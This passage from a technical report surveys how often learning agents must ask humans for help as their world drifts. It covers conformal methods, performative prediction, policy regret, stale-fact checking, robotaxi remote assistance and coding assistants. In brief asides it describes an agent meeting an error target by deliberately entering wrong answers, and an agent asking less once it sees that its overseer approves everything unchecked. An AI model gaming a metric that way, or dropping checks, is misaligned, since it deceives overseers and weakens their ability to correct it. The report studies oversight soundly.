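The same paper uses these intervals to decide when a robot should ask a human expert for help. The robot learns a task by copying the expert, predicts the expert's next movement, and asks when the interval around its prediction is too wide. The expert also intervenes at random on 20% of steps, so the robot can discover errors the intervals missed.

In a simulation, the robot learned to carry a cup to a goal, and partway through the test the expert chose a new goal. With the conformal method, the share of steps on which the expert intervened rose from about 20% to about 60%. With EnsembleDAgger, an existing method in which the robot asks for help when several copies of its policy disagree, the share stayed close to 30%. Copies that learned from the same old demonstrations can agree and still be wrong about the new goal. The conformal method's miss rate peaked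 at 0.4 and settled at 0.2, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 1.0 and settled at 0.4. When the expert kept the same goal, the share of steps with an intervention stayed near the 20% minimum for all the methods.

The researchers also taught a real robot arm to wipe a line off a whiteboard. The expert gave 50 demonstrations with straight strokes and later switched to a zigzag. After the switch, the arm requested about 35 time steps of help, far more than when the expert kept to straight strokes. After retraining, its zigzag was clearer than those produced by two of the three other methods. This was a single task, and the researchers judged the strokes by eye.

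The researchers chose by hand how wide an interval had to be to trigger a question, so the coverage guarantee didn't determine how often the robot asked. With a low threshold, the simulated robot asked on 70–80% of steps before anything had changed. With a very high one, it might never ask and would rely on the expert's random interventions.

### Checks can become rare, but requests may not

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study an agent that must either act or ask at each step, so it never finds out how its own actions turned out. It asks at random on a T^(−1/3) share of steps. Each answer shows how every possible shortlist length would have done. The agent then favours lengths that would have included the right answer without being longer than necessary.

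Coverage is the share of steps on which the agent gives a list containing the right answer. The designer chooses a level β, and for any sequence fixed in advance, expected coverage over T steps is at least β minus a term of order T^(−1/3). Suppose β is 0.95 and the agent chooses among 16 list lengths over a million steps. It asks on 1% of steps, and the theorem guarantees expected coverage of at least about 90.7%, even counting each question as a miss. Against the worst sequences, choosing carefully when to ask is provably no better than asking at random.

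The query rate therefore decays even if the world never stops changing, but only because long lists count as answers. "One of these eight codes" is always correct, but it doesn't help a clerk who has to enter one. If the clerk asks the director whenever a list contains several codes, those requests add to the random checks. The earlier minimum then applies again, and the query rate stays above zero if the best guess keeps being wrong more often than the target error rate allows.

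### A limit on the answers given

Adaptive conformal inference measures errors as a share of all steps. If the clerk asks about 90% of invoices and makes errors on 5% of all invoices, half of the decisions the clerk makes alone could be wrong. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses a more relevant measure, the share of the system's answers that are wrong.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) limits the share of a language model's released answers that fail an automatic check. In its example, a hospital's contract allows at most 5% of its medical assistant's released answers to fail. The limit applies to this hospital at every moment, so a good average over the year can't make up for a bad week. The system rates its confidence in each answer and releases the answer if that confidence passes a threshold. The method tries to find the most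 permissive safe threshold among 15 candidates.

Each threshold has a running score that works like a gambler's stake, starting at £1. The gambler bets that at most 5% of the answers this threshold would release fail the check. With a moderate bet, each pass multiplies the stake by 1.025 and each failure multiplies it by 0.525. If more than 5% fail, the stake shrinks on average, and the chance that it ever reaches £150 is less than 1 in 150. This follows from the martingale inequality that Cohen and Hutter used to keep the weight of the truth from falling too low. A threshold is certified when its stake reaches £150, so the chance that any of the 15 thresholds is falsely certified is at most 15 in 150, or 10%.

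In this example, a flawless model would need 203 answers to be certified, and each failure would take about 26 more passes to offset. The paper's own rule for sizing the bets gives smaller bets when the limit is strict, so even a flawless model would need about 1,800 answers at a 5% limit.

The system releases no answers until it has a certified threshold, and from then on it uses the most permissive one. Khosravi and Huo prove that, with high probability, the share of failures among N released answers never exceeds the limit by more than a term of order 1/√N. With the settings in their experiments, the guaranteed probability is only 80%.

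One certificate is enough if the model is stable, meaning that the failure rate below each threshold never rises, because a threshold that was safe when it was certified remains safe. The number of answers the system withholds while it waits for the certificate doesn't depend on how long it runs afterwards, so their share tends to zero. An operator who trusted the model to stay stable could also stop checking.

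Under drift, an old certificate may describe a model or a set of questions that no longer exists. The basic version never withdraws certificates, so a second version cancels them all on a fixed schedule and starts again. The estimated delay after each restart is about 100–400 rounds, and the suggested interval between restarts is 1,000–2,000 rounds under moderate change. The system would then have no certificate for 5–40% of rounds, and a human would have to handle those rounds. Later certificates also need more evidence, to keep the total chance of a false one at 10%. The tenth takes about 1.8 times as long as the first, and the hundredth about 2.7 times as long.

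These figures assume that the check is automatic and runs on every answer, including those the system withholds. If a human does the checking, the operator can check a random share of the answers. In one test with a limit of 40%, the first certificate took 70 rounds when every answer was checked and 705 when a tenth were. The system broke the limit at some point in 1 of 20 runs with every answer checked and in 6 of 20 with a tenth checked.

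### Results on language models

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on eight sets of questions, using small models that mostly specialise in one field. The table compares it with adaptive conformal inference on four of those sets.

| Questions | Failure rate if the model answers everything | Limit | Selective acting: released | Selective acting: failures among released | Adaptive conformal inference: released | Adaptive conformal inference: failures among released |
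|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 31.5% | 20% | 39% | 11.4% | 75% | 23.2% |
| Financial arithmetic | 25.7% | 20% | 50% | 8.2% | 71% | 24.1% |
| Legal precedents | 34.0% | 25% | 50% | 20.3% | 81% | 28.0% |
| School mathematics | 5.0% | 5% | 72% | 2.6% | 100% | 4.8% |

Selective acting stayed within the limit throughout all ten runs on every set, while adaptive conformal inference exceeded it at some point in all ten. On school mathematics, adaptive conformal inference finished below the limit but had exceeded it earlier. It was not designed to stay within the limit at every point, since it guarantees only a long-run average. The tests also repeated each set of questions 30 times in shuffled order, so they show little about drift.

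Two other tests involved more change. In one, the researchers retrained a mathematics model after each of eight batches of 100 problems. The most permissive safe threshold fell three times, so the stability condition failed even in this short test. In the other, they rearranged the questions in 16 ways, for example with the easy ones first. Selective acting never broke the limit in 160 runs, while adaptive conformal inference broke it in 135. However, selective acting released no answers in 9 of the 16 arrangements, although the abstract says it released answers in every setting.

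### What an average allows

All these methods count errors without regard to how much harm they do. A 5% target allows about 500 errors in 10,000 invoices, and the bound is the same whether one of them is a mislabelled box of pens or a forged invoice that bankrupts the company. Plaut and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the chances of surviving each step, so one disastrous step makes the whole product low. A much stricter target wouldn't solve the problem, because adaptive conformal inference becomes more cautious only after an error and so can't protect an agent from an error that ends the run.

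The errors can also come in a row. If an easy stretch has raised the clerk's setting to 0.5, a sudden switch can cause 106 consecutive misses before the lists include every code. Errors can also fall mostly on one kind of case. In the test with the retrained mathematics model, the error limit was 40%, but 49% of the answers it released to the hardest problems were wrong.

An agent can meet the error target without being useful. A clerk who asks about every invoice makes no errors, and Skalse and colleagues note that an agent can trivially guarantee coverage by always listing every option. A clerk could even hit a 5% target exactly by asking about 19 of every 20 invoices and deliberately entering the wrong code for the other.

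## An agent whose own actions change the world

In most of the cases so far, the agent's actions did not affect how the world changed. The exception is when the agent causes the change, as when suppliers pad their invoices because the clerk pays small ones without question. If the suppliers' reaction settles down, the clerk can learn it once and then ask less and less often, as it would in a fixed world. If every adjustment by the clerk provokes another by the suppliers, the clerk will keep needing to ask.

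### Retraining on data the model has shaped

When people respond to a model's forecasts, their responses change the data the model trains on next. Perdomo and colleagues began the study of this effect in 2020 and call it *performative prediction*.

Suppose the clerk estimates the average invoice each quarter and questions only invoices well above the estimate. Suppliers learn the figure and pad their bills accordingly. In hundreds of pounds, the average invoice is then

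10 + 0.5 × the clerk's estimate.

Each quarter the clerk adopts the latest average as the new estimate. If the first estimate is 0, the next ones are 10, 15 and 17.5. Each round halves the distance to 20, so the estimates approach 20. An estimate of 20 produces an average invoice of 20, so retraining no longer changes it. Such a model is *performatively stable*, meaning that it is the best model for the data that results from using it.

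The outcome depends on the response factor, which is 0.5 here. If the factor is r, the stable estimate is 10/(1 − r), and each round multiplies the estimate's distance from that value by r.

| Response factor r | Successive estimates | Stable estimate | Rounds until within £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 10, 10, 10 | £1,000 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5 | £2,000 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0, 10, 19, 27.1 | £10,000 | 88 |
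| 1 | 0, 10, 20, 30 | none | never |

In the general theorem, ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The curvature of the loss, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β measures how much a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss. Repeated retraining converges if ε is less than γ/β and may not converge otherwise. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the threshold in the table is 1.

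Below the threshold, the agent causes a finite total amount of change and has a finite amount to learn. A clerk who suspects that the estimates influence the invoices doesn't need to wait for the estimates to converge. An estimate of 0 led to an invoice of 10, and an estimate of 10 led to an invoice of 15. If the response is a straight line, the clerk can calculate from those two rounds that the stable estimate is 20.

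A world can keep changing forever and still follow a fixed rule that an agent only has to learn once. Suppose the clerk forecasts how many suppliers will ring each Friday, and suppliers avoid days that they expect to be busy. If the clerk forecasts no calls, ten suppliers ring, and if the clerk forecasts ten, nobody does. A clerk who always forecasts the previous Friday's number will alternate between 0 and 10 forever. A clerk who knows the rule forecasts five, and five suppliers ring.

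However, the agent's influence makes outside drift worse. If the base figure of £1,000 rises by £10 for an unrelated reason, the stable estimate rises by £20 when r is 0.5 and by £100 when r is 0.9. If the base figure keeps drifting, the clerk has to track a stable estimate that moves further than the base figure does.

### Stable models can be bad ones

At the stable estimate of £2,000, the clerk's forecast is accurate, but the company pays twice what it would if suppliers ignored the estimate. Retraining is meant to make a model accurate on the present data, and a model can become accurate in this sense while making the world worse.

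*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can match the outcomes it causes, across every group and forecast one might check, and still have the highest loss of any model under comparison. For example, suppose that forecasting an event at any probability makes it happen with that probability. Every forecast is then perfectly calibrated, but forecasts of 0% and 100% are never wrong, while a forecast of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25, the largest possible.

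Retraining can also lead towards the worst choice. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where this happens whenever the response is between half the convergence threshold and the threshold itself. Something similar can happen to the clerk when ordering paper. The supplier's discount, in pounds per tonne, is 0.7 times the number of tonnes the company ordered last month. Storing x tonnes costs x²/2 pounds, so the best order at any given discount is equal to the discount. The company has been ordering ten tonnes, the most it can store, so this month's discount is £7. The clerk orders seven tonnes, next month's discount is £4.90, and the orders shrink towards zero, along with the company's gain from the discount. If the clerk had kept ordering ten tonnes, the company would have gained £70 − £50 = £20 every month.

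In this example, the result depends on what the clerk asks. If the clerk asks each month for the best order at today's discount, the director can truthfully answer 7, then 4.9, then 3.4, and the orders still shrink. Asking once which order to keep placing would be enough to prevent this. An agent that asks only when its forecasts are poor would never ask here, because it forecasts the discount almost perfectly.

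### Damage that ordinary regret leaves out

Standard measures of regret can miss this kind of loss because they compare actions only in the situations the agent has brought about. The clearest example is the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which a single choice fixes the agent's rewards for ever. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step, Hell gives 0, and the run lasts 1,000 steps. If the agent picks the action that leads to Hell at the first step, every later action gives the same reward, so the regret measured on its own states is zero from then on.

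Plaut and colleagues instead let the mentor and the agent each run separately from the same starting point and compare what they collect. The mentor goes to Heaven, the agent goes to Hell, and the regret is T − 1, or 999. To prove their guarantee they split this regret into two parts:

- *State-based regret* is what the mentor would earn in the mentor's own situations minus what the mentor would earn in the agent's situations.
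- *Action-based regret* is what the mentor would earn in the agent's situations minus what the agent earns there.

In Heaven or Hell, all 999 units are state-based. Suppose a supplier adds £80 to a £400 invoice. The director would refuse the extra charge, and the supplier would not try again. The clerk pays it, and £480 becomes the agreed price, which the director would then have to honour. After 1,000 invoices the company has lost £80,000. Only the first £80 of that loss is action-based. The other £79,920 is state-based, because it comes from being in a situation the director would never have entered.

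This distinction affects how strong some of the earlier guarantees are. Plaut and colleagues point out that most earlier work on asking for help guarantees only safety, and that the reward guarantees that do exist, such as Cohen and Hutter's, take the agent's past errors as given. Cohen and Hutter's agent eventually does about as well as the mentor would from the same point, but that point may be Hell. Only their separate theorem about unprecedented events gives some protection against getting there.

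The guarantee of Plaut and colleagues still holds when the agent's own actions change the world, because in their model the rule that links each action to the next situation is fixed. Suppliers pad in response to the clerk, but they always respond in the same way, so both average regret and the query rate can still tend to zero. The agent's actions can still lead it to ask more questions by taking it into new territory, as in the earlier calculation. The agent also has to ask before it acts, because no answer can help once it is in Hell.

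### Comparing with the world the agent could have had

*Policy regret* extends this idea to worlds that need not follow any fixed rule and to agents without a mentor. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, let the loss at step t depend on every action the agent has taken so far. They write it as f_t(X₁, …, X_t). The policy regret against a single repeated action y is the expected value of

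Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − Σ f_t(y, …, y).

Ordinary regret replaces the second sum with Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y). It compares the agent with competitors that each play a fixed action y while the world still reacts to the agent's own past actions. An agent can make its ordinary regret small by taking an action that ruins every option at the next step, because its competitors then do as badly as it does. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the world reacts to past actions.

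The clerk who let the paper orders dwindle has almost no ordinary regret, because ordering nothing is best when there is no discount. But the clerk's policy regret, compared with a standing order of ten tonnes, is £20 a month.

Arora and colleagues prove that no agent can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every reactive world. In their example, the loss at each step after the first depends only on the agent's first action. It is 1 if that action was y and 0 otherwise. If there are two actions, the agent must choose one of them first with probability at least one half, and y can be that action. Over a million steps, the expected policy regret is then at least about 500,000, while the ordinary regret is zero.

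This is Heaven or Hell again, and the agent can solve it by asking one question of a mentor who knows the right first action. But the world may contain many such choices. If each new supplier permanently judges the company by how the clerk handles its first invoice, the clerk faces a separate irreversible choice with each supplier. If the clerk can't learn from one supplier how to handle another, and new suppliers keep arriving at a steady rate, the query rate levels off, as it did on the endless line of new situations.

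### When the world forgets

An agent can learn without a mentor if the world is *m-memory-bounded*, meaning that the loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. In the paper supplier example, m = 1 because the discount depends on last month's order.

Arora and colleagues' method is to take any standard bandit algorithm and slow it down. The agent holds each action for a batch of τ steps and then gives the algorithm only the average loss over the batch. The first m steps of a batch may still reflect earlier behaviour, but the rest show how the world responds to an agent that always acts this way. If R(J) is the original algorithm's regret over J steps, the policy regret is at most

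τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term grows with the batch length τ because longer batches mean fewer batches to learn from. The second shrinks with τ because actions taken before a batch affect a smaller share of it. For ordinary bandit problems, a well-chosen batch length gives policy regret of order T^(2/3), instead of the usual √T.

Suppose the clerk chooses between two payment services that give faster treatment to loyal customers, judged by the last ten payments. A clerk who switches often never finds out how either service treats a loyal customer. With EXP3's bound for R, the best batch size over a million payments is about 350 payments, and the policy regret per payment is at most about 0.09. Over a billion payments, that bound falls to about 0.009. Here the agent can learn the effects of its own actions once, without help. If each trial carries a serious risk, though, repeating a bad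 action for hundreds of steps is much more dangerous than trying it once.

### How much of the movement is the agent's own

Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, measures outside change and change caused by the agent in the same unit, the *Fisher–Rao distance*. This distance reflects how easily data can distinguish one distribution from another. For bell curves of equal width, it is the gap between their means divided by their standard deviation. At each step, the world moves by the amount it would have moved without the agent, plus an amount due to the agent's action. The drift budget C_T is the sum of both amounts over T steps.

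The theory asks how well an agent's record of past losses predicts the losses its models would have had one step later. Zaichyk proves that the expected gap is of order

T^(−1/2) + C_T/T,

and that no better rate is possible in general. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the second is the average movement per step.

When all the drift is feedback-driven, C_T contains only the agent's own effect. In the retraining example, the average invoice moves from £1,000 towards £2,000. If invoices have a standard deviation of £1,000, this total movement is 1 on Zaichyk's scale, however many rounds follow. The table leaves out constants and compares this case with an agent that moves its world by 0.01 at every step.

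| Steps T | Sampling term | Drift term, change settles | Drift term, change continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

In the last column, experience stops helping after about 10,000 steps, even though only the agent is changing anything. Zaichyk notes that policies that react to temporary fluctuations can sustain this kind of change, while steadier policies reduce it. A help-seeking agent that revises its policy after every answer can therefore create its own need to ask again.

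The agent may not be able to tell from its losses that any of this is happening. Zaichyk's second lower bound uses worlds that repeatedly take a small step of size δ in one direction or the other and then return. Each excursion affects the one-step-ahead loss in proportion to δ, but provides evidence about its direction only in proportion to δ². Halving the size of the steps and doubling their number therefore keeps the total effect the same but halves the evidence. With small enough steps, the total effect is still substantial, but the agent can't identify it from the record.

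Steady-looking losses are therefore a poor reason for the agent to stop asking for help. A separate source of information may reveal drift that doesn't show up in the losses. The agent could also keep its policy fixed for a while, since any drift that continues then comes from outside the agent. This test is an inference from how Zaichyk divides the drift, and it fails if the world responds slowly to the agent's actions.

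### Colleagues who are also learning

An agent can change its world by influencing other agents that are learning. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) studies an agent in a game whose rules never change but whose other players keep updating their policies, so the rules seem to drift to any one player. Malenfant asks how long a reusable skill survives, defining a skill as a pattern of steps that appears in a large share of successful attempts.

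Suppose a colleague in the warehouse leaves delivery notes in a tray, and the clerk's routine is to collect each note, match it to the invoice and pay. The colleague gradually learns that emailing the notes is easier. Payments still succeed, but fewer and fewer of them start with a note from the tray.

A pattern survives only while its share of successes stays above a chosen level. If a fraction ε of all attempts changes and only half of attempts succeed, all the change could fall on the successful ones, so the pattern's share can drop by up to 2ε. Malenfant combines this with a limit on how much the colleague's policy changes per episode. Suppose the pattern's share is ten percentage points above the chosen level, half of attempts succeed, each attempt has at most ten steps, and the colleague's policy changes by at most 0.0001 per episode. The skill is then certain to last at least 50 episodes.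 If the limit on policy change is halved, it lasts at least 100.

This is only a minimum, because a colleague who stops changing may never disrupt the skill. If the colleague keeps moving in the direction that erodes it, the skill's lifetime is inversely proportional to the colleague's learning rate. Malenfant proves this for a two-route game like the tray and the email. Suppose the colleague starts by using the tray 90% of the time, and the routine fails the clerk's standard once that share drops below 80%. With a reward advantage of 1 for email, the formulas give a lifetime of about 680 episodes at a learning rate of 0.01 and 6,800 at 0.001.

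The clerk has to ask about this change only once, because nothing else changes after the colleague switches to email. But if the colleague then adapts to the clerk's new routine, the clerk adapts in turn, and neither ever settles, the clerk has to keep asking. If each adaptation makes another skill obsolete, the query rate is proportional to how fast the colleagues learn and falls to zero only if their learning slows down.

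A monitor can sometimes give warning before rewards fall. In a simulated control task with 64 test runs, a system that stepped in when the pattern's share fell earned a reward of 0.994, almost as much as one with perfect foresight. A system that waited for rewards to fall earned 0.458, no better than doing nothing. But the change in that task did not come from other learners. The only test with learning partners covered eight pairings, and in it the warning score that Malenfant had specified in advance did worse than watching rewards. A different score did much better, but Malenfant chose it after seeing the results. No such monitor can detect that the agent has lost a skill if that skill still appears in successful attempts.

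### Users who stop responding

People may also react by withdrawing. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users whose opinions lie between −1 and 1. After a click, a user's new opinion is a weighted average of the user's original opinion, the current opinions of the user's contacts, and the recommended content. Without a click, the average includes only the first two.

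A user with no contacts starts with an opinion of 0, and the platform always recommends content at 1. Each new opinion is the weighted sum of the original opinion (0.4), the present opinion, which replaces the contacts' opinions (0.4), and the recommended content (0.2). If the user clicks every time, the opinion moves to 0.2, then 0.28, then 0.312, and eventually settles at one third. This user is passive, so the platform needs to learn the effect of its recommendations only once.

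A reactive user halves the probability of clicking whenever the opinion has moved by 0.25 or more. Two clicks in a row are enough to move it that far. As long as the probability stays above any fixed level, two clicks in a row will eventually happen again and trigger another cut. The probability therefore tends to zero, and the opinion returns to 0. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove the general result for one reactive user among passive ones. If the reactive user has contacts, the platform still influences that user indirectly, because the contacts keep clicking.

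The change the platform caused has settled in a state where nobody clicks on anything. All recommendations now earn the same, so a comparison on the platform's own states would show no regret. In this model the probability of clicking never rises again, so the loss is permanent. If the platform had recommended content at 0.7, the opinion would have settled at about 0.23 and this user would have kept clicking. The platform only needed to learn the user's tolerance, but it had to ask early. The results assume a constant recommendation and a rule for users that can only reduce clicking, so they do not show that real users leave for good.

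### Questions that keep the world honest

The agent's questions are also actions, and the world may respond to how often it asks. This case is a simple calculation that goes beyond the papers above. Suppose a supplier can add £80 to an invoice. If the clerk doesn't ask the director about it, the supplier keeps the £80. If the clerk does ask, the director always spots the padding, and the supplier loses a contract worth £1,520. Padding pays off unless the clerk asks about more than

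80/(80 + 1,520) = 5%

of invoices, chosen at random.

A clerk who asks about slightly more than 5% of invoices sees no padding. The answers contain no new information, so by the standards of the earlier sections the clerk should stop asking. But if the query rate falls below 5%, padding becomes profitable again. A rate that declines as t^(−1/3) falls below 5% after 8,000 invoices. To prevent padding, the query rate has to level off above 5%, even though the clerk knows exactly how suppliers behave and the rules never change.

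The minimum depends on how much a supplier stands to lose. If the loss were £15,920 instead of £1,520, asking about 0.5% of invoices would be enough. If someone else did the checking, such as an auditor who inspects a random 5% of payments afterwards, the clerk's own rate of asking could still fall towards zero.

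## Agents in use: stale memories, driverless taxis and coding assistants

In theory, an agent in a world that keeps changing has to keep asking for help, and how often depends on how fast the world changes. There is much less evidence from working systems. One controlled test shows how an agent should ration its checks when its stored facts go out of date. For driverless taxis and coding assistants, most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them.

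### Facts that go out of date

In *ERRAND*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) test a small language model as an agent in a simulated world. The agent works through delivery orders for 2,000 steps using a briefing of 26 facts, such as which paths are open and what things cost. Every fact is true at the start, but facts then change without notice, and some later change back. An agent that never rechecked its briefing succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on a fact that was still true, and on 6.3% of those that relied on a fact that had changed.

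To recheck a fact, the agent has to go to the relevant place and test it instead of asking a mentor. This takes steps it could have used to carry out its orders, so, like the clerk, it must decide whether an answer is worth the interruption.

ERRAND is a rule for making that decision. For each fact, the agent keeps a probability q that the fact is out of date. Without new evidence, q moves towards a long-run level, just as the clerk's confidence in a cost code fell towards a half when the director might redraw it on any day. Let ℓ be the loss from using a stale fact and g the loss from doing without a true one. Settling the doubt is then worth

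min(qℓ, (1 − q)g).

If q is low, the agent would use the fact anyway, so a check helps only if the fact is stale. If q is high, the agent would do without the fact, so a check helps only if the fact is true. The expected gain from checking equals the gain from deferring in the off-switch game, for an action worth g if the fact is true and −ℓ if it is stale. It is zero when the agent is certain either way.

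The agent multiplies this value by the number of times it expects to use the fact before the answer goes out of date, with a discount that depends on location, and divides by the number of steps the check takes. It makes the check if the result exceeds a threshold value per step, which Wu and colleagues call the wage. The wage rises when the agent is using up its allowance of checks and falls when it has allowance to spare, but never below a minimum.

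Suppose the clerk loses £20 each time they use an outdated code and £5 each time they ignore a note that is still right. The clerk expects to use the note ten times, and checking it takes an hour, worth £30. The check is worthwhile when q, the chance that the note is outdated, is between 15% and 40%. If there is a 1% chance each day that the director redraws the code by tossing a coin, q reaches 15% after 36 days, so the clerk checks about every five weeks. If the clerk expected to use the note 50 times, a check would be due after about a week.

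If a clerk is too busy to check for 160 days, q passes 40%, and the upper limit means the note is no longer worth checking. ERRAND's agent can recover from this because it notices the true state of anything it passes while working on its orders, at no extra charge.

With a limit of 12 rechecks per 100 steps, the agent with the pricing rule succeeded on 71.9% of the steps that Wu and colleagues scored. An agent that rechecked its most doubtful fact whenever the limit allowed succeeded on 61.9%, and one that never rechecked succeeded on 51.1%. With no limit, the agent with the pricing rule rechecked on 11.0% of steps and succeeded on 71.4%, while the agent without it rechecked on 70.7% of steps and succeeded on 67.4%.

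The 11.0% is an average over the whole run, so it does not show whether the rate was falling. The formula for the query rate of a drifting quantity suggests it would level off, because the facts kept changing at a fixed rate and the wage could not fall below its floor. The agent also relied on stale facts more often later in the run. Under the limit of 12, stale facts accounted for 7.2% of its uses of facts in the first 500 steps and 12.2% over all 2,000, partly because every fact was true at the start.

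### A tenfold range of drift

Wu and colleagues also varied the speed of change in a second simulated world. The table gives the percentage of steps on which each agent succeeded. The fixed-schedule agent rechecks each kind of fact at an interval taken from published estimates of how long such facts stay true.

| Agent | Drift 0.1 | Drift 0.25 | Drift 0.5 | Drift 0.75 | Drift 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
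| ERRAND | 69.7 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 66.5 | 67.5 |
| ERRAND, given the true drift rate | 71.7 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 68.0 | 70.4 |
| Rechecks the most doubtful fact whenever possible | 66.0 | 65.2 | 63.5 | 61.1 | 62.5 |
| Fixed schedule | 68.3 | 65.9 | 58.2 | 50.6 | 46.7 |

ERRAND stayed between 66.5% and 69.7% across the tenfold range of drift rates, while the fixed schedule fell from 68.3% to 46.7%. When facts changed slowly, the published intervals were about right and the schedule did nearly as well as ERRAND. When facts changed fast, the schedule kept refreshing them on their due dates and missed the ones that had changed. At the highest drift rate, it did much worse than the agent that rechecked without any prices. ERRAND was not given the true drift rate, and providing it would have added between 1.5 and 2.9 points.

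The sweep measures success but not the number of rechecks, so ERRAND could have rechecked more often as drift rose while its score stayed nearly flat. Adaptive conformal inference can similarly hold its error rate steady by asking more questions. The results also depend on the model. In the first world, with the limit of 12, ERRAND led the agent without prices by 10.0 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 2.1 points with a 4-billion-parameter model.

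### What a measured rate can hide

Wu and colleagues could vary the drift while holding the tasks and the model fixed, but outside a simulation the tasks, the people and the rule for asking for help all change along with the agent.

Suppose the clerk would once have asked about 4% of domestic invoices and 10% of foreign ones, and now asks about 2% and 5%. If the company had only domestic suppliers then and two thirds of its invoices are foreign now, the overall rate is still 4%, even though the clerk has halved the rate for each kind. Someone who saw only the overall rate would conclude that the clerk had learned nothing.

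The rate of requests for help can also fall without any learning. A clerk who used to ask when less than 95% sure, and now asks only when less than 90% sure, will ask less often and make more mistakes. So will a clerk who stops asking after noticing that the director approves everything without looking.

### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi is a help-seeking agent in the ordinary sense. When it meets something it finds ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to a control centre. A person there looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path, and the car's software decides whether to follow the advice. The industry calls this *remote assistance*.

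In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles how often their vehicles request remote help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from his office, reports that all seven refused to answer. The trucking company Aurora (2026) wrote only that the frequency varies. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, replied that its rate changes continually and that the companies' numbers are not comparable. As of March 2026, there was no published request rate for any of these fleets, let alone one that covered several years. *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026) reported that Markey was asking the US road safety regulator to investigate.

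Waymo, the largest operator, came closest to describing a trend. In its reply to Markey, it wrote that software improvements had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile over time and that it expected the improvement to continue. It gave no figures. If the claim is right, it fits the theory's prediction for an agent that learns faster than its world changes. But requests per mile would also fall if the cars drove more of their miles on easier roads, or if Waymo's engineers raised the level of uncertainty at which a car requests help. Waymo says its cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed, so it could cut requests without improving the cars' driving.

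The number also depends on what counts as help. Waymo says that its cars settle the vast majority of requests themselves before a person has answered, so a count of requests would be far higher than a count of answers. In an oversight letter, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey notes that a former Waymo remote operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, which would be 7,500 times over 250 working days. Waymo reported 21 "disengagements" for 2020, over more than 600,000 miles. Markey's office calls the reason for the discrepancy unclear. Waymo and the operator may have counted different events.

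Motional, another taxi developer, published the only numbers that compare two dates. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped a car past an unusual stationary obstacle. By early 2026 the share was about 6%, which Motional attributes in its reply to better lane changing and avoidance. The drop is good evidence that the cars now handle obstacles better, but we can learn little from it about the total number of interactions. If there were 100 interactions per 10,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles, and the other kinds stayed at 10, the total would have fallen to about 11. If obstacle cases stayed at 90 instead, the total would have risen to 1,500. The second case is hard to believe, but any total in between is also compatible with a 6% share.

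### How many helpers for how many cars

Staffing limits how much help the cars can receive. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is one helper for about 43 cars. With 70 on duty around the clock, helpers work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes for each ride.

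Helpers therefore can't be driving these cars remotely. But the number of helpers doesn't show that requests are rare. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 helpers could give three or four answers per ride, but they could also be idle most of the time and give one answer every hundred rides. Some also do other work, such as dealing with collisions and the police. Estimating the query rate from a staffing ratio would require knowing how busy the helpers are, and Waymo also treats its ratio of helpers to vehicles as confidential.

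The ratio of remote operators to vehicles can also reflect regulation more than need. According to the website Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since relaxed the rule. A Chinese fleet could therefore have gone from one operator per three cars to one per ten even if its cars needed help just as often.

Helpers' capacity can also limit requests. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote in its reply that it monitors its helpers' workload and makes fewer taxis available when that workload is too high. This protects the quality of the answers, but it also lets Zoox keep the workload steady even if each car asks for help more often.

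The most useful comparison for this report would be the rate of help requests before and after a company enters a new city. The replies don't include these figures, although Waymo says it records requests by city and time of day. The evidence that new territory brings new questions is only indirect. Zoox gives its helpers extra training whenever it extends its service area, and Waymo retrains all of its helpers every six months. These practices show that the companies expect the helpers' work to change, but not that the cars request help more often.

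The helpers can also be wrong. Markey's office describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. Every company had assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. In the theory of help-seeking agents, asking is usually the safe choice, but this car broke the law by following the answer it got.

### Coding assistants: questions and interruptions

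There is much more data on coding assistants, though nearly all of it comes from one company. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, an assistant that writes and runs code on a user's computer. The assistant may stop to ask a clarifying question, and the user may interrupt it. Until August 2026, its default settings also made it ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Only the clarifying questions resemble those in the theory, because the assistant decides when to ask them, whereas it had to request permission however sure it was.

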